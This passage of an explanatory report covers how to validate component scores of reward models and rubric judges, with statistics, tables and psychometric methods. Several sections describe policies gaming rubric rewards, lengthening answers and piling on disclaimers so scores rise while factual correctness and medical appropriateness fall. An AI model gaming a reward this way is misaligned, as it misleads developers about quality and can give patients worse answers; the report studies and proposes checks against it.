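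Part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may come from how it is measured. When a policy stops improving, fewer of the new credits reflect real gains, so mistakes make up a larger share of them even if the judge is no less accurate. But GPT-4o-mini's reward also kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy's score peaked at .293 at step 200 and fell to .277 by step 450, a decline that the initial agreement of 82.9% did not predict.

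### Criteria that followed length

A second problem occurred even with the better judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers divided the rubric criteria into those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that reward the absence of something, such as an error. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

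To relate these changes to length, the researchers took 500 prompts at eight checkpoints and subtracted each prompt's average across the checkpoints. This removes differences in difficulty between prompts, which had hidden the relationship between rubric scores and errors in a pooled analysis. Length then correlated .525 with the presence criteria and −.005 with the absence criteria. Presence criteria for quite different things all correlated with length, including lists of items (.32), specific facts (.37) and safety disclaimers (.42).

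These correlations describe what changed together during training. They don't show that longer responses met more criteria at any one checkpoint. Any two quantities that rise steadily over training will correlate, and the absence criteria had almost no average trend that could correlate with length. The researchers say the correlations do not establish causation. Some of the relationship is legitimate, since covering more of the required content takes more words.

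The panel also rated responses on a scale of 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric, which gives a separate measure of several qualities. The table shows these ratings next to the most closely related criteria.

| Quality | Related criteria | Criteria met | Rating without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Required facts | 24.1% → 38.5% | 4.56 → 5.63 |
| Safety | Disclaimers | 25.6% → 60.4% | 5.76 → 5.61 |
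| Factual correctness | No incorrect statements | 36.2% → 39.1% | 4.85 → 4.00 |

The two measures agree only on completeness. If a developer had labelled the disclaimer criteria "safety", the safety score would have more than doubled while the judges found the answers no safer. Overall, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it.

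Factual correctness may have fallen because the policy made more claims, rather than because a larger share of them were false. In a sample of 200 prompts, the presence criteria correlated .44 with the number of claims and .20 with the number of incorrect claims, but −.01 with the share of claims that were incorrect. The rating scale was based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. More false statements are still worse for a patient, even if the error rate is the same.

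The researchers also tested checkpoints from this run on HealthBench prompts. Length rose from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, completeness rose by .84 points, and factual correctness fell by .42. The same pattern therefore appears on prompts from another source, but the evidence still comes from a single training run, because the researchers trained each configuration only once.

### Is length the cause?

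Later experiments changed the reward to find out what drives the pattern. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on the same medical dataset with a different judge. Response length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. The model met more of the presence criteria (35.3%, up from 20.3%) but fewer of the absence criteria (37.2%, down from 40.4%). Giving the absence criteria more weight hardly changed the length.

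They then added precision, the share of sentences that were both factually correct and needed for at least one criterion. Combining precision and rubric coverage in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, cut the length by more than half. The policy still met 34.9% of presence criteria, so most of the extra text had not been needed to meet them. It now met 42.9% of absence criteria.

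Length is not the whole explanation, however. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

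Changing how the criteria combine helped more. Giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group brought appropriateness to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss without rewording any criteria. With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the crucial advice by meeting several easy criteria. Correcting the scores only for length would not have fixed this problem.

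### Training attribute scores and an overall reward together

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a reward model with two heads. One learns overall preference from pairs of responses, and the other learns five attributes from HelpSteer2's ratings. Training both heads updates the same underlying model, so the attribute ratings influence the features the overall head uses to compute its score.

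The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset and on the attribute ratings. They tested only the overall head, using held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and two datasets not used in training. GRM, the strongest earlier method on two of these three test sets, adds a text-generation objective to reward model training.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
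|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three such models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Joint training | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

Joint training scored nearly 10 points higher on HHH-Alignment than training on preference alone. On MT-Bench, it only tied with GRM and did slightly worse than three combined models. With 40,000 pairs, it was best on all three datasets, though by just 0.2 points on MT-Bench.

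When the researchers trained the overall and attribute models separately and averaged their scores, the weaker attribute model lowered the quality of the averaged score, which did worse than the overall model alone at picking the best of several responses. After joint training, the overall head alone did about as well as the average of both heads. Attribute ratings can therefore improve an overall reward even if developers never add the attribute scores to it.

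None of this shows that the attributes are distinct. Joint training raised the attribute head's RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 with a larger base model, but this measures how well the average of the attributes predicts preference. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where the $r_k$ are the $K$ attribute scores, $r_s$ is the overall score, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants, with $c$ not negative. A high overall score therefore guarantees a certain average attribute score when $c$ is positive. That is the reverse of discriminant evidence, and the theorem concerns predicted scores, which could be high because of a flaw in the shared features.

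The same problem affects the paper's comparison of trained policies. Training on the plain overall reward raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Training on the joint model's overall head raised all five. But the joint model also produced the attribute scores, so in the second case the reward and the evaluation came from the same features. Lai and colleagues' factuality results had a similar weakness. Comparisons judged by GPT-4o are better evidence. The policy trained on the joint model's reward beat the one trained on the plain reward in 71% to 76% of them, but they covered only overall quality.

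An attribute model trained alone gave RM-Bench's detailed and concise responses nearly the same verbosity scores on average. After joint training, the average scores differed by about .3, but the published table shows the concise responses scoring as more verbose. The paper may have reversed the scale without saying so. If it did, joint training made the verbosity head better at detecting verbosity. Otherwise, the head measures conciseness instead.

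### Checking validity during training

Developers should repeat the validity tests on responses from successive checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they can sample several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts, obtain the aspect scores and an independent measure of each quality, and recompute the correlations among responses to the same prompt. They should also compare how far each aspect score and its independent measure have risen since training began. An aspect score that rises while the independent measure stays flat or falls, as happened with the disclaimer criteria, is a warning even if the correlations look unchanged. But a fall in the correlations may only mean that the responses now vary less in quality.

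The first check should come early in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that its medical models' appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 retraining steps, and then more slowly to 23.8.

Frequent panel or human ratings are expensive, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper signal. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compute how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Across checkpoints, the shrinkage had a correlation of .91 to .97 with the panel's reward, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The gap could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't be used to identify which aspect score has failed.

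The independent measure must also differ enough from the training reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterwards. The related judge's scores therefore understated how much the answers had worsened.

Even a judge from another model family may not reliably show whether training helped. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on summed criteria in 1.2% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90.3%. A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident about whether training had helped, and only human ratings of a sample could show which judge to trust.

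## How can components be validated without treating the overall reward as the standard?

Developers can compare each aspect score with independent labels for the quality it is named after, and treat the overall reward as another score to validate. Published checks often do only part of this. *FACES* (2026) trains a model for emotional support conversations, and had three annotators rate 150 responses on five reward dimensions and on overall quality. It reports how well each reward matched the ratings for its own dimension, and a correlation of .72 between the combined reward and overall quality. The same ratings could have been used, without further annotation, to check whether the emotion reward also tracked the strategy ratings.

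### A study for a small team

The study needs at least three qualities, each defined by what it includes and what it excludes. Factuality could be the share of checkable statements that are true, with omissions counted under completeness instead. Clarity could be how easily a reader can follow the answer, whether or not it is right.

At least three methods should score all three qualities, and no two should share a model family or a source of labels. One workable set is the reward model under test, a second model from a different family and trained on labels from a different source, and human annotators who did not label either model's training data. A program can also help check factuality, but no good program exists for checking clarity.

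Popular reward models are not necessarily independent of one another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes five well-known reward models, four of them built on Llama or Mistral. ArmoRM and Eurus-RM-7B have different bases, but both learned partly from UltraFeedback. The source of labels matters even when the base model is the same. *TIGER* (2026) trained one base model on different raters' scores for research ideas. In two comparisons between language-model raters, a reward model trained on one rater's scores predicted that rater's scores 8 to 9 percentage points better than a model trained on the other rater's scores did.

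At most one of the three methods should be an LLM judge, because additional judges bring little independent information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language-inference questions. Their errors were so similar that the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while the corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges' errors correlated .53 within a model family and .34 across families, so using judges from different families helps only somewhat.

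Each quality should have its own group of annotators. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowdworkers rate restaurant reviews and personal profiles on five criteria, either in separate tasks or all at once. Rating everything at once reduced the variance among one worker's five ratings of the same text from .538 to .338 for reviews and from .558 to .404 for profiles. A halo effect would reduce the variance, but it may not be the only cause. Ratings from separate days probably differ more because they contain more random error, and workers who rated everything at once avoided extreme ratings in general. Separate tasks cost $0.02 per rating, or $0.10 for all five criteria, twice the $0.05 for rating them together.

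The team could collect four responses to each of 400 prompts, taking some responses from the current policy and some from an earlier checkpoint so that quality varies. One annotator would rate each response on each quality, and a second would repeat a quarter of the ratings to estimate reliability, for a total of 6,000 human ratings. The team would also record the overall reward for every response.

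The team should write down its predictions before scoring any responses. Among responses to the same prompt, human ratings of factuality and completeness might correlate at .2 to .6, because knowing the subject helps with both. Clarity should be weakly related to factuality, and its correlation with completeness could be negative, since fuller answers are often harder to follow. Each aspect score should correlate more strongly with labels for its own quality than with labels for the other two.

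The team should also state which results would count against the scores, as Chen and colleagues did for their distinction between a claim's scope and its strength.

### How precise are 400 prompts?

Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for a correlation $r$ with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = .45$ and $n = 400$, $z$ is .485 and its standard error is .050. The 95% interval for $z$ is .386 to .583, which converts to correlations of about .37 to .52. Few studies report such intervals. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

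The formula assumes 400 independent observations. Using $n = 1{,}600$ because each prompt has four responses would give an interval of .41 to .49, which is too narrow. If a prompt asks about a drug that the factuality head wasn't trained on, the head will probably misjudge all four responses, so the fourth result adds little information to the first three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that adjusts for correlation within such groups. A group of four counts as one observation if its results are perfectly correlated, as four if they are uncorrelated, and as something in between if they are partly correlated.

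Subtracting each prompt's average removes errors that affect all its responses equally, but the head may still distinguish good responses from bad ones better on some prompts than on others. If it does so equally well on every prompt, the four responses narrow the interval to about .40 to .49. Comparing responses in pairs doesn't avoid the problem, because the six pairs formed from four responses share responses. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used 1,200 such pairs from 200 groups of four research proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals for models' scores by 11% to 27% but didn't change the models' ranking.

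The team should report correlations between prompt averages separately, and compute each prompt's average reward model score and average human rating from different responses. In *Poolwise*, these averages correlated .40 to .58 across HelpSteer prompts when they came from the same responses, but only .22 to .31 when they came from different ones.

Two correlations can differ detectably even when their confidence intervals overlap. In the report's first invented matrix, human factuality ratings correlated .45 with the factuality head and .38 with the completeness head. With 400 independent observations, the intervals are .37 to .52 and .29 to .46, which overlap a lot. But both correlations use the same responses and human ratings, and the two heads correlate .80, so chance tends to move both correlations in the same direction. The interval for their difference of .07 is about .01 to .13, which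 excludes zero.

To get such an interval from grouped data, the team can draw 400 prompts at random with replacement, keeping every response and score for each. It then recomputes both correlations and their difference, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a similar procedure for paired comparisons, keeping each pair together and recomputing the difference in every resample.

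Even 400 prompts are too few for some comparisons. The factuality head correlated .45 with human factuality ratings and .40 with human completeness ratings, and the interval for that difference runs from about −.05 to .15. Distinguishing the two correlations would take about 1,500 prompts. Results for small subsets, such as 40 medical prompts, need particular caution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard intervals based on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

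### What does a score add to the overall reward?

To measure the incremental validity of a factuality score, evaluators first predict independent factuality labels from the overall reward alone, then from the overall reward and the factuality score together. The incremental validity is the increase in explained variance ($R^2$) from the first prediction to the second. Because the factuality labels are the standard, merely agreeing with the overall reward does not raise a score's incremental validity.

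The earlier invented example had an overall reward $H$ with a length bias, a noisy but unbiased factuality score $X_1$, and a score $X_2$ that followed length more than factuality. Selection by agreement chose $X_2$. For two predictors,

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{FH}^2 + r_{FX}^2 - 2\,r_{FH}\,r_{FX}\,r_{HX}}{1 - r_{HX}^2}$$

where $F$ is true factuality, which the labels are assumed to measure perfectly. $H$ correlates .50 with factuality, so it explains .25 of the variance by itself. Adding each candidate gives

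$$R^2_{H,X_1} = \frac{.25 + .64 - 2(.50)(.80)(.40)}{1 - .16} = .68, \qquad R^2_{H,X_2} = \frac{.25 + .36 - 2(.50)(.60)(.86)}{1 - .74} = .36$$

$X_1$ therefore adds about .43 and $X_2$ about .11, which reverses the choice. If the labels had a reliability of .70 and their errors were random, both gains would shrink by 30%, to .30 and .08, but $X_1$ would still add more. The next table adds two more candidates, raw length and $X_3$, the factuality score with a bias towards short responses.

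| Candidate | Pairs ranked as by $H$ | Correlation with factuality | Added explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | 83% | .60 | .11 |
| Length | 75% | .00 | .24 |
| $X_1$ | 63% | .80 | .43 |
| $X_3$ | 42% | .60 | .57 |

In this example, the two rules rank the candidates in opposite orders. Disagreement with $H$ does not by itself increase incremental validity, because a random number would agree with $H$ on only 50% of pairs and add nothing.

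Length is unrelated to factuality, yet it has more incremental validity than $X_2$ because the regression gives it a negative weight, which subtracts some of the length bias in $H$. $X_3$ benefits in the same way. Incremental validity therefore measures only how useful a score is alongside this particular overall reward, and the correlation with factuality labels is what shows whether the score measures factuality. $X_3$ belongs in the total, but by itself it measures factuality no better than $X_2$ does.

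The team should fit the regression on some prompts and compute the gain on others, because adding a predictor never worsens a regression's fit on the prompts used to estimate it.

Random error in the overall reward can also make a component seem distinct when it measures the same thing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that two noisy measures of the same quality can each appear to add predictive information. In one of their cases, both measures had a reliability of .80 and the underlying quality correlated .50 with the outcome. With 300 observations, researchers would wrongly conclude that the measures were distinct more than 65% of the time, and more data would make this error more likely. The second measure adds only about .02 to explained variance, but a large sample makes even that statistically significant.

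Most of $X_2$'s gain comes from random error in the overall reward. Without that error, the overall reward alone would explain $.25/.74 = .34$ of the variance in factuality, which accounts for .09 of the .11 that $X_2$ adds. A developer can check for this by training the overall reward model several times and testing how well the average of its scores predicts the labels. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that explicitly include measurement error. If the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values.

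Educational testers ask a similar question about subscores, such as the mathematics part of a general test for teachers. According to *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011), a subscore adds value only if it predicts the examinee's true subscore better than the total score does. In the teachers' test, the mathematics subscore met this standard (.85 against .76), but those for reading, social studies and science did not. A survey of 25 tests found that 16 had no subscore that added value. In simulations, subscores needed about 20 questions each and a corrected correlation with one another below about .85 to add value. Sinharay (2019) shows how to apply standard significance tests to the comparison.

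The subscore method needs no outside labels, but it defines the true subscore as whatever the subscore measures reliably, so a consistent bias counts as part of the true subscore. $X_2$ would pass easily despite its length bias, because it has no random error and the overall reward explains only 74% of its variance.

Reliability is still worth checking before paying for labels. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that a subscore's incremental validity can't exceed the reliability of the part of the subscore that the total does not predict. If that part of a factuality score is almost entirely noise, no set of labels will show that the score adds much.

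### From result to action

| Result | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The score tracks labels for its own quality best and adds to the overall reward | It measures what its name says | Keep |
| Two scores are inseparable, and so are the human labels and the definitions | One quality has two names | Merge |
| The score tracks labels for another quality better than its own | The name is wrong | Rename, then test under the new name |
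| Human labels separate two qualities, but the scores do not | The training labels or the shared model mix them | Relabel with separate annotators and retrain |
| The score tracks no label and adds nothing | It is mostly noise or an irrelevant feature | Drop |
| Two definitions are clearly different, but neither labels nor scores separate them | The sample may not separate them | Keep both for now and collect different responses |

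If the training labels for different aspects, after correction for unreliability, correlate with each other much less than the model's scores do, the model is probably the source of the extra correlation, and new labels may not help.

Merging subscores can produce a more reliable score. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of combining "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into one physics score. They also recommend taking a suitably weighted average of a subscore and the total score, which is usually more accurate than the subscore alone. Averaging doesn't work as well for reward models, because combining a factuality score with a biased overall reward would add that bias to the factuality score.

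The last row of the table is easy to confuse with the case for merging. Rönkkö and Cho imagine a study of hair colour and gender that samples only blonde men and dark-haired women. The two always go together in that sample, as accuracy and completeness would if the responses came only from a very strong and a very weak model. The team would need short answers with no mistakes and thorough answers with several, or controlled edits that change one quality at a time. Until it has them, it should report one combined score. Choosing responses this way changes the correlation between the qualities, so the new sample can show whether the scores are separable but not how closely the qualities are related in normal use.

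### Are independent labels worth the cost?

Careful labels are expensive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a method for checking accuracy that took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text. At that price, checking 1,600 responses of that length once would cost $48,000. Using two responses per prompt instead of four would halve the cost, and the 400 differences between them would still give the interval of .37 to .52, so cutting responses is better than cutting prompts. Shorter answers with facts that are easy to look up would save more, though the results might not hold for long answers.

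Human raters can also mix qualities, as the experts who rated summaries may have done with coherence and relevance. Using separate groups of annotators prevents one person's impression from affecting several ratings, but both groups may still prefer long answers. In the worked example, if the labels followed length as well as factuality, length could account for up to about 18% of their variance before $X_2$ added more than $X_1$. When the rule was agreement with the overall reward, a length share of 1.6% in that reward was enough to favour $X_2$.

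Controlled edits can test annotators as well as models for biases that every method and annotator shares. For example, changing a date shouldn't lower annotators' clarity ratings.

A distinct score may not improve the trained policy. Even a perfectly accurate factuality score gives the policy nothing to learn from if all its responses to a prompt are equally factual, and a score that is valid before training can become invalid during it. Validation shows what a score measures on the responses in the study. To find out whether the score improves the policy, developers have to train with and without it and compare the resulting policies on labels not used to produce the reward.

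### Which uses need distinct scores?

Two scores that can't be told apart may do no harm if developers use only their sum. If both measure the same thing with independent random errors and a reliability of .80 each, their average has a reliability of .89, so keeping both helps a little. But keeping both also changes the weights. If the factuality and completeness scores are identical, adding them to clarity gives clarity a third of the weight instead of half. If the two scores share a length bias, the sum counts that bias twice.

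Developers who rank responses by a total score, predict overall preference, or use attribute ratings as extra training data for an overall reward need evidence that the total or the resulting reward works for that purpose, but they don't need discriminant validity.

Anyone who interprets or adjusts one component score separately needs evidence that it is distinct from the others. Raising the weight on factuality to get more accurate answers works as intended only if the factuality score doesn't mainly measure something else. The same condition applies when developers say a new policy is more factual because its factuality score rose, or tell a user that an answer lost points for incompleteness. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* requires evidence of distinctness whenever a test reports more than one score.

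Diagnosing strengths and weaknesses is especially hard because it relies on differences between scores, which are noisier than the scores themselves. Sinharay and colleagues split the test for teachers into three short forms with ten questions per subject and identified 384 people who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on one form. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Among people with the opposite profile, only about half scored higher in science. A developer who compares aspect scores to decide what to train a policy on next could also mistake noise for a real difference.

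A minimum standard for one quality also needs a score that measures that quality separately. *FACES* multiplies its rewards for understanding the user, for strategy and for outcome, so that a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. If all three measured the same general impression, $r$, the product would be $r^3$, which ranks responses exactly as $r$ does, so no quality would be separately protected. Likewise, a safety threshold needs a score that stays low for a dangerous answer even if it is accurate, complete and well written.
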